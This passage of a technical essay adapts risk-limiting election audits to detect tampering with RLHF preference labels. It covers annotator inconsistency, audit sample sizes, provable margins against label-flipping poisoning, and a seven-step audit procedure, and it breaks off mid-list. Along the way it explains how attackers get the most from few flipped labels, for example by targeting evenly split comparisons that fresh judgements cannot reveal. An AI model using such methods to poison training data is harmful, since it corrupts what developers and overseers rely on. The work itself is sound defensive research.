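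Asking people to check the record doesn't help much. In a 2018 Tennessee election with machine-printed ballots, 47% of voters didn't look at theirs at all, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds. In an experiment with a machine programmed to change one vote on every ballot, only 7% of voters noticed. An audit against a log of clicks, like an audit of those printouts, can confirm only what the machine recorded.

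Wu found that annotators are about as inattentive as voters. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers. In four trials each, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. They noticed the swap in only 9% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never noticed it. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then called the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, "specific and accurate". The page did not show the two answers side by side, which made the swap harder to spot, but a typical confirmation screen wouldn't show both answers either.

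An auditor could test the interface more reliably by placing staff among the annotators and having them note their choices privately. If the software changed 1% of all choices at random, about 300 noted choices would have a 95% chance of including at least one change. This works only if the software can't distinguish the testers from everyone else.

### Asking the same person again

If there is no log, the auditor has to go back to the annotators. The simplest approach would be to show them the stored label and ask whether it is theirs, but Wu's result rules this out. If annotators recognised 9% of altered labels and never raised a false alarm, the auditor would need about 3,300 confirmations to rule out 1% alteration. The real number is probably higher, since Wu's participants had made their choices only moments earlier. The auditor would instead have to hide the stored label and ask for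 a new choice.

People don't reliably repeat their choices either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to each of their own past questions, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% for answers they had called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better". With so few cases, the overall figure is uncertain by at least ten percentage points in either direction. The 24 mismatches include any cases where the person switched to "about the same", so full reversals may have been rarer.

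Larger samples exist for ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. They found 683 such pairs in PRISM, and the scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them (19.9%). In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) differed by that much. The PluriHarms rate is partly due to a looser definition of similarity, which matched some prompts that really did differ in how harmful they were. For prompts that differed only in wording, 29% of score pairs were more than 15 points apart. One annotator gave a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 and a reworded version a score of 0.

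In 44 of the PRISM cases, the text was identical both times. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers people give without having an opinion. They classified another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, which depend on what the person is thinking about at the time. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases. The scores also aren't choices between two answers, so a shift of 15 points reverses a preference only if the other answer's score is close enough. Even so, these cases are strong evidence that an honest annotator can give conflicting judgements of the same text.

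Annotators answer some questions more consistently than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference, because it doesn't depend on what the annotator wants from an answer.

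An auditor can't look up the repeat rate for a typical dataset because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the same person rarely sees the same output twice in the most widely used preference datasets. The rate may also change during a shift. Annotators who spend hours reading distressing material might start to prefer different answers, and if many of them changed in the same direction, averaging wouldn't remove the effect. Researchers could test this hypothesis if the log recorded the time and session.

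### Asking someone else

When other people judge the same answers afresh, how often they agree varies from one dataset to another. In *TaP* (2025), annotators compared two answers to each of 300 prompts, with ties allowed, and agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, only 56% of the time. When that dataset was new, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. An auditor who treated the judgements of Wu's participants as the trusted record would have counted 44% of the labels as wrong.

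Training helps people agree, at least on ratings. For *Play Favorites* (2025), an in-house team scored AI outputs under detailed guidelines. The researchers removed anyone who repeatedly failed attention checks, and a more expert team annotated 210 examples as a reference. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time. That is good for a quality check but far below the near-perfect agreement among auditors reading paper ballots.

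Selecting annotators for consistency can also change the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. An auditor who hired only very consistent people might therefore disagree systematically with honest labels from a broader group.

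AI judges are more repeatable, and in *TaP* they agreed with each other more than 90% of the time and with people up to 90% of the time. But on the personal questions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge predicted the user's choice only 60% of the time, even with access to the same personal information. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 studies in which people had classified texts, and found that AI models generally agreed less with people on the tasks where people agreed less with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people averaged 0.61 with each other in the seven tasks where they agreed more, and nearly all the models reached 0.47–0.64 with them. In the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and most models reached 0.29–0.44.

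An AI judge can also be consistently wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated a set of AI responses almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.967. Human inconsistency therefore probably doesn't explain the places where two AI judges differed substantially from them.

### Why fresh judgements need such large samples

In an audit, disagreement produces many mismatches unrelated to tampering and hides some of the labels that someone altered.

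Take the invented dataset of 100,000 comparisons and suppose that honest people disagree on 25% of them. An unaltered label then conflicts with a fresh judgement 25% of the time. A reversed label conflicts 75% of the time, because it conflicts whenever the original would have matched. If someone reverses 1% of the labels, the overall rate of disagreement is

0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.255.

The disagreement rate rises from 25% to 25.5%. In general, reversing a share f of the labels raises a rate of d by f(1 − 2d).

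The auditor has to distinguish those two rates while keeping the chance of confirming an altered dataset at 5%. A useful audit should also have a good chance of passing a clean dataset, say 90%, which statisticians call its power. The standard formula for the number of fresh judgements is

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² · d(1 − d) / (f(1 − 2d))²,

where 1.645 and 1.282 are the values from the normal distribution for 5% and 90%. With d = 0.25 and f = 0.01, n is about 64,000, compared with 298 error-free checks of a log. A running test like the one in Stark's ALPHA would need about 45,000 on average, although many audits would take longer.

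The table applies the formula to disagreement rates measured in the studies above, still with 1% of labels altered.

| Disagreement rate | Where researchers measured a similar rate | Fresh judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | AI judges and people at their best, *TaP* | 12,000 |
| 20% | Different people, *TaP* | 38,000 |
| 25% | None (the running example) | 64,000 |
| 32% | The same people three days later, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 144,000 |
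| 37% | Researchers and annotators, HH-RLHF | 295,000 |
| 44% | New participants and existing labels, Wu | 1.4 million |

Several of these are larger than the dataset. At 25% disagreement, asking three people about each comparison and taking the majority view would reduce the number of comparisons needed from 64,000 to about 33,000, if everyone is equally likely to depart from the consensus. But this would make the audit more expensive, because it would take about 100,000 judgements in total.

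All of these figures assume that the auditor knows the honest disagreement rate almost exactly. If the auditor believes the rate is 25% when it is really 24.5%, a dataset with 1% of its labels altered would show a rate of 25.01% and look clean. If the true rate were 25.5%, a clean dataset would look altered. Estimating the rate from a separate set of untouched comparisons would raise the requirement to about 128,000 judgements for each set, and the auditor would need a way to confirm that the separate set was untouched.

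Small changes in procedure can move the disagreement rate by more than half a percentage point. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though the annotators confirmed the task was the same. Its own study of ten annotators found a shift of 0.07. When labels are split evenly between two answers, a fall of 0.09 means 4.5 percentage points more disagreement, which is nine times the effect of altering 1% of the labels.

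Fresh judgements also give the audit no equivalent of counting every ballot, which establishes who won an election. An auditor who collected a new judgement for all 100,000 comparisons would find about 25,500 mismatches, of which only 750 would involve altered labels. The other 250 altered labels would match the new judgement by chance. The auditor could not tell from these results which labels to restore.

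Fresh judgements work much better for finding a dishonest annotator, which a log can't do. Someone who always picks the worse answer would disagree with a trusted annotator about 75% of the time. Rechecking ten of their labels would have a 92% chance of finding at least six mismatches, compared with 2% for an honest annotator. But catching someone who lies on only one comparison in ten would take about 640 rechecks of their labels. A sensible audit would therefore use the log to detect tampering and keep fresh judgements for investigating individual annotators.

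### Borrowing from ambiguous ballots

Election officials face a mild version of the same problem when a voter marks a ballot unclearly. Appel and Stark report that only about one in 10,000 of the 2.4 million ballots in Minnesota's 2008 Senate election was too ambiguous for the state board to interpret. *The Decisive Power of Indecision* (Fuller, Pai and Russell, 2024) cites estimates of up to 0.5% for mismatches between paper and machine records. At a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, even error rates of around one in a thousand more than double the audit sample, to 1,220 ballots.

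One proposal is to include uncertainty in the machine's record of each ballot. A "conservative" record lists every plausible reading of a ballot. A "Bayesian" record gives each reading a probability, such as 72% for one candidate, 2% for the other and 26% for no vote. Auditors still choose a single reading for each ballot they draw, but an unclear mark no longer counts as a full error. In simulations with a 1% margin, the Bayesian version reduced the number of ballots officials would need to draw by over 10%.

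The conservative version fails for preference labels because too many of them are ambiguous. It assumes the worst plausible reading of every unclear ballot, which works when few ballots are unclear. Two people disagree at most half the time on any comparison, even when opinion is evenly split. An average disagreement rate of 25% therefore means that at least half of the comparisons, or 50,000, have more than one plausible label. If changing 1,000 labels could change the outcome, an audit that assumed the worst about 50,000 could not confirm it.

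A Bayesian record seems more promising. Someone would estimate how likely people are to prefer each answer in each comparison, and the auditor could give more weight to the clear cases. If half of the comparisons were unanimous and the rest evenly split, any mismatch on a unanimous one would prove an error. But an attacker could alter only the evenly split comparisons. For these, d is 50%, so f(1 − 2d) is zero, and no number of fresh judgements would reveal the change. Those labels may also matter a great deal. Wu found that reversing labels on the pairs that a reward model scored closest together did much more damage than reversing the same number of clear ones.

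Another proposal in Fuller, Pai and Russell's paper adapts better to preference labels. In a competitive audit, each candidate's representatives submit their own record of all the ballots. If two records support different winners, they must contradict each other on at least one ballot, and inspecting that ballot gives evidence against one of them. The number of ballots to inspect doesn't depend on the margin, provided at least one record is accurate.

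For labels, the vendor and the developer could each keep a full copy of the dataset. A program would find every row where the copies differ, and the auditor would only have to establish which copy was right. This would take few fresh judgements because they would all concern disputed rows. If a trusted annotator agrees with the original label 75% of the time, each judgement shifts the odds between the two copies by a factor of three, and about six judgements on average would identify the altered copy at a 5% risk. That calculation fails if the attacker altered only comparisons on which annotators are evenly split, and if someone altered both copies in the same way, there would be no disputed rows.

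## How many altered labels would change what the reward model concludes?

The margin for a reward model is the smallest number of altered labels that could change the outcome. It can't be calculated from vote totals, so someone has to work out how far the model's scores could move if a given number of labels changed, without knowing which ones.

Researchers can't test every set of altered labels, because there are more than 10¹⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 labels from 100,000 and each would need its own training run. They can instead set upper and lower bounds on the margin. If they find 200 labels whose reversal changes the outcome, the margin is at most 200, and if they prove that no set of 49 labels could change it, the margin is at least 50.

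An audit needs the lower limit on the margin, because overestimating the margin can break the risk limit. Suppose the true margin is 1,000 altered labels and the auditor uses 50. Any file with a wrong outcome has at least 1,000 altered labels, and therefore at least 50, so the 5% risk limit still holds. If the true margin is 50 and the auditor uses 1,000, the auditor would calculate that a sample of 298 labels is enough. But 50 altered labels could be enough to change the outcome, and 86% of such samples from a file with that many would show no mismatches, leading the auditor to confirm the outcome.

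### Choosing the outcome

The most direct outcome to audit is which answer the reward model scores higher in each of a fixed list of test pairs. If the audit has to confirm every pair, the margin is the number of altered labels needed to reverse the most fragile one, and a long list will almost always include some near-ties. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping 10% of the labels at random. Accuracy on the 8,552 test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the order changed in about 11% of them. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between training runs, but a list with that many close pairs could still have a margin of one or two labels.

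A developer can avoid this by listing only pairs with a wide score gap. At a gap of 0.5, the model predicts that 62% of people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developer can also allow a few reversals. Suppose the outcome is that at least 95% of 1,000 test pairs keep their order. That outcome fails only if at least 51 pairs reverse, and any 51 pairs include one whose gap is at least as large as the 51st smallest on the list. If the pairs are otherwise similar, that gap sets the margin instead of the smallest one. The developer has to choose the list and the number of reversals allowed before the auditor draws the sample.

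The outcome could also be which of several items ranks first. This suits a developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of 64 candidate answers. This outcome can be broken into test pairs, because the winner stays the same as long as none of the other 63 answers overtakes it. Similarly, a top group stays the same if no item outside it overtakes one inside it, as in an election for several seats.

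Users eventually interact with the trained language model, or policy, so a third candidate is the distance between the policy trained on the file and the one that the original labels would have produced. Kusaka and colleagues proved that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy only if they give every pair of answers the same score gap. Almost any altered label would change some gap slightly, so this outcome needs a tolerance. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use one in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, where they measure distance by adding up the differences in the probabilities that the two policies give to answers. But they also warn that in two-stage RLHF, the effect of a reward error on the final policy depends on the reinforcement learning that follows. An audit of labels can't control that stage, so the order of test pairs is the more practical choice, although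 it doesn't show how the language model will behave.

### How few votes can decide a ranking

Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers, also uses the Bradley–Terry formula to rank the models. Each model has a single score, so fitting the scores is much simpler than fitting a reward model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm that the leader changed.

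| Ranking | Who judged | Votes | Removals that changed the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 (0.018%) |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

The two decisive Chatbot Arena votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it from second place to first. Altering a label reverses a vote instead of removing it, and reversing these two losses would have helped the model at least as much, so the margin for altered labels was at most two. With a margin of two, an audit at a 5% risk limit would have to check about 44,600 of the 57,477 votes, or 78%, even if it found no discrepancies.

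The margin depends mostly on how close the leading scores are, so a large dataset can still have a small margin. MT-bench had far fewer votes than Chatbot Arena but needed many more removals. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators may explain this. They also tried a more cautious ranking, which treats models as tied when the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap. Under that ranking, removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, still changed the group in first place on Chatbot Arena.

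Random tests would have missed the problem. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 each time, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other ranking, the leader stayed the same in all 100. Random swaps also had less effect than targeted ones in Wu's experiments. In the smaller of the two reward models, swapping a random 30% of labels reversed about 20% of test pairs, whereas swapping the 30% with the smallest score gaps reversed 40%. A developer who estimated the margin from random swaps would greatly overestimate it.

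The search by Huang and colleagues can't provide a margin for an audit either. Every change it finds is real, but it can miss smaller sets that would also work, so its results are only upper limits on the margin. The search took under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes, and a developer could still run something similar as a useful warning before paying for an audit.

### A lower limit for linear reward models

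Lower limits need a proof, which is simplest for a linear reward model, where developers train only the last layer. Let φ(x,y) be the list of features of answer y to prompt x, and let θ be the list of weights. The score is θ·φ(x,y), the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. For comparison i, let v_i be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other answer. Then θ·v_i is the score gap in favour of the label.

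Developers often add a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. The Bradley–Terry loss then becomes

L(θ) = −Σ log σ(θ·v_i) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where λ is the strength of the penalty and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Training adjusts the weights to bring the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss, to zero. Comparison i contributes −(1 − σ(θ·v_i))·v_i to the gradient. Reversing its label changes that contribution to σ(θ·v_i)·v_i, a difference of exactly v_i whatever the weights are. Yang and colleagues proved this for a linear form of DPO and showed that the same holds for linear reward models. An auditor can therefore calculate, before anyone trains the model, how much each altered label could shift the gradient.

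The next step is to compare the weights fitted to the file, θ_file, with θ_orig, the weights that the original labels would have produced. At θ_file the gradient of the file's loss is zero. The gradient for the original labels differs by one vector, v_i or its reverse, for each altered label, so its length at θ_file is at most Σ‖v_i‖, summed over the altered labels. The ridge penalty makes the loss curve upwards by at least λ in every direction, so if the gradient at some point has length s, the minimum is at most s/λ away. Therefore

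‖θ_file − θ_orig‖ ≤ Σ‖v_i‖ / λ.

Yang and colleagues use this argument to show when a trained model must end up close to an attacker's target. Applying it to a test pair takes one more step, which isn't in their paper. Let u be the difference between the features of the two test answers and g their score gap. Moving the weights by a distance s changes the gap by at most ‖u‖·s. The pair is certain to keep its order if

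‖u‖ · Σ‖v_i‖ / λ < g.

If λ = 100, the gap is 0.5, and all vectors have length 1, the left side is the number of altered labels divided by 100. Fewer than 50 altered labels therefore cannot reverse the pair, so an auditor can use a margin of 50.

The auditor can compute every quantity in this condition from the file as it stands. Reversing a label reverses the direction of v_i but doesn't change its length, so tampering can't hide a comparison's influence. If the lengths differ, the auditor has to assume that the altered labels are the most influential ones. The auditor therefore sorts the comparisons by length, longest first, and adds up the lengths until the total reaches λg/‖u‖. The margin is the number of comparisons added.

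The condition also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum. If training stops slightly early, the remaining gradient reduces the margin. A remaining gradient of length 1 reduces it as much as one altered label that changes the gradient by a vector of length 1.

### How cautious the linear bound is

A small example with a known margin shows how loose the bound is. Suppose 1,000 people judge the same two answers and 600 prefer the first. Altering 100 of those 600 labels would produce a tie, so the true margin is 100. The model has a single feature, equal to 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second.

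| Ridge penalty λ | Fitted score gap | Margin from the bound | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.287 | 29 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 81 | 100 |

The bound is safe in both rows but too low, because it counts only the penalty's resistance to change and not that of the other labels. A stronger penalty shrinks the score gap, but in this example the product λg still grows, approaching 100 as λ increases.

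With a very strong penalty, the reward model's weights are nearly proportional to the sum of all the v_i, so fitting the model is much like counting weighted votes. Each comparison adds a fixed amount, u·v_i, to the case for one test answer over the other, and an auditor could add up these amounts to calculate the margin almost exactly. However, such a model ignores overlap between comparisons. If 500 of them show the same preference about answer length, it counts that preference 500 times, so it would probably predict people's choices less well.

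The bound is of little use when the penalty is weak. If λ were 1 and the gap still 0.5, even one altered label would make the condition fail. Developers usually average the loss over the dataset instead of summing it, so the running example's λ of 100 would be 0.001 in their code.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), a later paper by Yang, Xu and Lai, does not use the penalty. It mainly concerns defences that discard influential comparisons, given an assumed number of altered labels. In their proofs, the researchers assume that the weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting values, so that the data themselves give the loss some upward curve. Their limits also hold at every step of training, not just at the minimum.

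In the running example, though, the data alone would provide very little curvature. If 100,000 vectors of length 1 were spread evenly over 4,096 features, the curvature in any direction would be at most 0.25 × 100,000/4,096, or about 6.1. A gap of 0.5 would then withstand only three altered labels. Real features are much less evenly spread, so the curvature in the flattest direction could be close to zero.

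### Why the direction of each label matters

The margin of 50 is based on the assumption that all the altered labels push the weights in the same direction. If they push in different directions, the combined shift is smaller than the sum of the individual shifts. For example, two shifts of length 1 at right angles add up to a shift of about 1.4, and K shifts of length 1, all at right angles to each other, add up to a shift of √K.

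Yang and colleagues use this to derive certificates, which are proofs that no K alterations are enough to reach a particular target. Let G be the length of the gradient shift the attacker needs, B the length of the largest single shift, and μ the greatest similarity in direction between any two shifts, from 0 for right angles to 1 for the same or exactly opposite directions. No K alterations are enough for an exact hit if

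G² > B² · (K + μK(K − 1)).

This limits the length of a sum of K shifts, so it also applies to the test pair. The shift there has to reach λg/‖u‖, which is 50 in the running example. With μ = 1 the margin is still 50. With μ = 0.2 it rises to 110, and with μ = 0 it would be 2,500.

μ depends on the two most similar comparisons in the file. Two near-identical prompts with near-identical answers are enough to bring μ close to 1 and the margin back to about 50. Yang and colleagues obtained a μ of about 0.2 for 200 artificial vectors, but only by repeatedly redrawing them to make them less alike. A file of 100,000 real comparisons will almost certainly contain near-duplicates.

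They give another certificate that doesn't depend on a single pair. It replaces the right-hand side with K times the shifts' total squared length along the direction where they are most concentrated. In the running example this total is at least 100,000/4,096, or about 24, so the certificate can rule out at most 102 altered labels. If a tenth of the total squared length lay along one direction, the certificate couldn't rule out even one. Each of these limits is valid on its own, so an auditor can calculate them all and use the largest.

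The same approach guarantees almost nothing about the distance between policies. For a model with 4,096 features, Yang and colleagues' condition guarantees a distance below 0.1 only if the gradient shifts by less than 0.1 · λ/(2 · √4,096), which is 0.08 when λ is 100. In DPO, one altered label of length 1 shifts the gradient by τ, the weight on staying close to the reference model. A typical value of τ is 0.1, so a single altered label exceeds the limit.

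### The cost of reaching a chosen target

Kusaka and colleagues ask how many labels an attacker would have to alter to produce a specific reward model. With fixed features and no penalty, the labels affect the fitted weights only through one sum per feature. If there are many more comparisons than features, many patterns of altered labels give the same sums, and therefore the same model. The attacker can choose the pattern that alters the fewest labels.

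To find a lower limit on that cost, take any plan that would produce the target model and list the change it makes to each label. Then keep only the part of the list that affects the sums, and call it p. Every other plan for the same target has the same p. Kusaka and colleagues prove that the number of altered labels is at least

(sum of the squares of the entries of p) / (largest entry of p, ignoring signs).

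This follows because, for any successful plan, multiplying each entry of p by the corresponding change and adding the products gives the sum of the squares of p's entries. That sum can't be greater than the largest entry times the total change.

They also derive an upper limit. In tests on artificial data with 1,000 or 3,000 features, the plans that altered the fewest labels fell between the lower limit and a simple estimate based on the upper one. These two differed by a factor of three to four, which is fairly precise by the standards of this field. The smallest plan began to need fewer altered labels than the original one when there were about five times as many comparisons as features. The running example has 24 times as many. On HH-RLHF, the method reduced the number of altered labels in one existing attack by 20–30%, although the attack's effect also became weaker. The size of a known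 attack is a poor guide to the margin, because an attack that alters fewer labels may exist.

If the features are fixed and the larger set can reproduce everything the smaller one could, adding features never makes the attacker's task easier and may make it harder. A developer might therefore get a larger margin by using more features. The ridge condition doesn't reflect this possible benefit, because it doesn't include the number of features.

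Kusaka and colleagues' limit can't yet serve as an audit margin. It applies to one target model, but countless models would reverse the ranking of a given test pair, and the auditor would need to know the fewest label changes that could produce any of them. The proofs also assume that training finds the best possible fit, and that an attacker can change each label's probability by any amount instead of reversing whole labels. The second assumption is harmless for a lower limit because it only gives the attacker more freedom.

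### Why neural networks have no tight margin

Developers usually train the whole network, in which case nearly every step of the argument for linear models fails. The features change during training, so v_i is no longer fixed. Yang and colleagues show that reversing a label still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount depends on the network's current weights. Nobody can calculate that shift for a model that was never trained, such as the one the original labels would have produced.

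The loss also has many low points instead of one. A small gradient no longer means that the final weights are nearby, and a slight push early in training could lead to a different low point. Even with identical labels, two runs can rank a close pair differently if they start from different random weights or read the data in a different order. The definition of an outcome for a neural network therefore has to include the starting weights, the data order and the software. Including them makes the outcome definite but doesn't limit how far an altered label could move it.

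Kusaka and colleagues give a worst case for networks with trainable features. In principle, training could reshape the features so that the altered labels have to satisfy just one equation instead of thousands. The smallest number of altered labels that could satisfy that equation is a lower limit on the number an attacker needs. But they point out that real training is unlikely to find such a solution, and that the limit may be too conservative for a defender to use. Like their other limits, it covers only one target at a time.

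Experiments suggest that typical damage is much smaller than these worst cases. In Wu's tests, halving the average score gap took random swaps of about 16% of labels in a network with 86 million parameters, and about 33% in one with 2 billion. The larger network may be more robust, but the two also differed in design. Someone who carefully chose which labels to swap could need far fewer.

A developer who wants a provable margin can freeze the network and train only a linear last layer with a ridge penalty, at the expense of some flexibility. The bound then applies exactly, as long as the frozen layers weren't trained on the labels under audit, because altered labels could otherwise have changed the features. The margin applies only to this model, so the developer couldn't fit it just for the audit and then deploy an ordinary network.

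### Voting among separately trained models

There is one way to prove a margin for neural networks without analysing their training at all. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapt a method that other researchers developed for classification. The developer divides the dataset into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. Every comparison belongs to a single shard, so an altered label can affect only one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading option to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the leading option has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, then k altered items can't change the result as long as

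V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

This is the same calculation as an election margin, with the models' outputs counted as votes. It applies to any kind of network and covers altered answers and prompts as well as altered labels.

Ghitu and Wicker divided HH-RLHF into 20 shards and trained a language model on each with DPO. The 20 models then wrote each answer together by voting on every token (a word or part of a word). The table gives the share of test prompts for which the first token provably couldn't change.

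| Model | 1 altered item | 5 altered items | 9 altered items | 9 altered items, with a run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 95% | 70% | 46% | 62% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86% | 45% | 10% | 42% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 92% | 67% | 23% | 54% |

With 20 voters, the rule can cover at most nine altered items, even if the vote is unanimous. That is less than 0.006% of the roughly 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the answer goes on. With plain voting, it covered the first six tokens on average for one altered item, and half a token or less for nine.

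Preventing one particular harmful answer is easier than preventing any change. Ghitu and Wicker tested this by choosing an unsafe answer for each prompt and checking whether altered items could make the models produce its first token. They could rule this out for at least 95% of prompts with five altered items, but for only 26–55% with nine, depending on the model. An audit could check for a similar outcome, such as whether a certain dangerous answer ever outranks a refusal.

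The same method would work for a reward model, with each shard's model voting on the order of every test pair. Suppose a developer splits the 100,000 comparisons into 100 shards of 1,000, and 90 of the 100 models rank the first answer in a pair higher. The lead is 80 votes, so 39 altered labels can't reverse it, and the margin is at least 40. A run-off wouldn't help because there are only two options.

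The guarantee depends on three precautions. The developer has to assign comparisons to shards by a rule that ignores the labels, such as one based on a fixed identifier. Otherwise an altered label could move a comparison to another shard and affect two votes. Each model's training also has to be exactly repeatable, or votes could change for unrelated reasons. Finally, the developer has to use the voting group as the actual reward model, because a single model trained on the whole file might rank the pair differently.

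The number of shards limits the margin. To prove a margin of 1,000, a developer would need at least 2,000 shards, leaving 50 comparisons for each model, and all 2,000 models would have to agree. Models trained on so little data would probably disagree often. Running many models is also slow. In a separate experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing a software tool into 500 shards. They proved that the typical choice could withstand changes to about 0.5% of the examples, but a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on one graphics processor.

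The rule is also very pessimistic, because it assumes that one altered label gives an attacker full control of a shard's model. When Ghitu and Wicker simulated attacks on 10% of the preference data, far beyond what the rule covers, voting still reduced the attack success rate below 6% in every case. The true margin is probably much larger than the proven one, but an auditor can't rely on that.

### What a low margin costs

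The table shows how many labels to check at margins from the methods above, using the running example of 100,000 comparisons and a 5% risk limit. The numbers come from the election audit formula for a sample in which no errors are found.

| Proven margin | How a developer could obtain it | Labels to check if all match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 shards, unanimous vote | 25,900 |
| 40 | 100 shards, 90 votes to 10 | 7,200 |
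| 50 | Linear model, λ = 100, gap of 0.5 | 5,800 |
| 110 | The same, with no two comparisons more than 0.2 similar | 2,700 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 shards, unanimous vote | 298 |

If the true margin is 1,000 but the developer can prove only 50, the auditor has to check about 20 times as many labels as the true margin would require. A harmless fault can also lead to a full check. Suppose a software error altered 60 labels at random and changed no test pair. With a margin of 1,000, the audit would probably still confirm the outcome after a moderate sample. With a margin of 50, the audit cannot rule out 50 or more altered labels, because the file contains 60, so the auditor will most likely end up checking every label.

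Upper limits can help a developer decide whether to look for a better proof. If a search like the one by Huang and colleagues found 60 labels whose reversal changed the outcome, the true margin would be between 50 and 60. Even a perfect proof would then reduce the sample only from about 5,800 labels to 4,900. If the search found no such set of fewer than 5,000 labels, a better proof might reduce the sample much further, although the search could have missed a smaller set.

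## How would the audit run, step by step?

This risk-limiting audit for preference labels combines mostly existing parts, but it has not been tested on real data. The random draw and the stopping rule come from election audits, the margin comes from research on label-flipping attacks, and the practice of checking influential records more often than minor ones comes from accounting. The procedure suits a linear reward model with a ridge penalty, because an auditor can prove that model's margin from the file.

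### Seven steps

1. The developer freezes the training file and publishes its hash. The outside organisation that received the log's Merkle root confirms the root and the number of entries. A program then matches every row to exactly one log entry and lists the reason for each removed row.
2. The developer publishes the outcome and the training recipe. These include the test pairs, the number of reversals allowed, the frozen network, the penalty λ and the software version.
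3. The auditor calculates a margin m from the frozen file, such that fewer than m altered labels could not change the outcome.
4. The auditor rolls dice in public to produce a starting number, and a published program turns that number into a random sequence of rows.
5. For each row in the sequence, the auditor obtains the protected log entry, for example from the annotator's own device. The auditor checks the entry against the root and compares it with the row.
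6. The auditor updates the running measure of evidence, T, after each row.
7. If T reaches 20, the auditor confirms the outcome. Until then, the auditor continues sampling or moves to a full check. After a full check, the developer restores the altered labels and trains the model again, and the new result replaces the old one.

The dice roll is the fourth step because everything before it has to be final, as in an election audit. *MERGE* (2024), a paper on in-person voting at remote locations, describes a risk limit that holds no matter how an attacker distributes the wrong records, as long as the attacker commits to them before the draw.

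Log entries may arrive out of order if they come from many annotators' devices. Panda handles the same problem in tests of AI agents, where some runs finish sooner than others, by updating the evidence strictly in the order of the draw. A label auditor should do the same, because otherwise a vendor could delay the entries for altered labels until the matching ones had moved T past the threshold.

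Some entries may never arrive. In its manual for financial auditors, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) tells them to look for other suitable evidence in such cases and, if they find none, to treat the item as an error. The same rule would protect a label audit, but it is strict when the margin is small. With a margin of 50, losing the log entries for 50 of the 100,000 labels could force a full check. That check couldn't restore the missing labels, so the developer would have to remove those rows and train the model on the rest.

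### The guarantee and its proof

If the original labels would have produced a different outcome, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of confirming the reported one.

To prove this, let N be the number of rows, and suppose the original labels would have produced a different outcome. Fewer than m altered labels can't change the outcome, so at least m labels were altered, and the share of rows that match the log is at most 1 − m/N. The running test is designed to reject this hypothesis. When the hypothesis is true, T has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. The auditor can confirm the reported outcome early only if T reaches 20, so the chance of a wrong confirmation is also at most 5%. If the auditor moves to a full check instead, the developer retrains on the original labels and gets the right outcome.

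As in an election audit, only the draw involves chance, because the margin follows from the file and the training recipe.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

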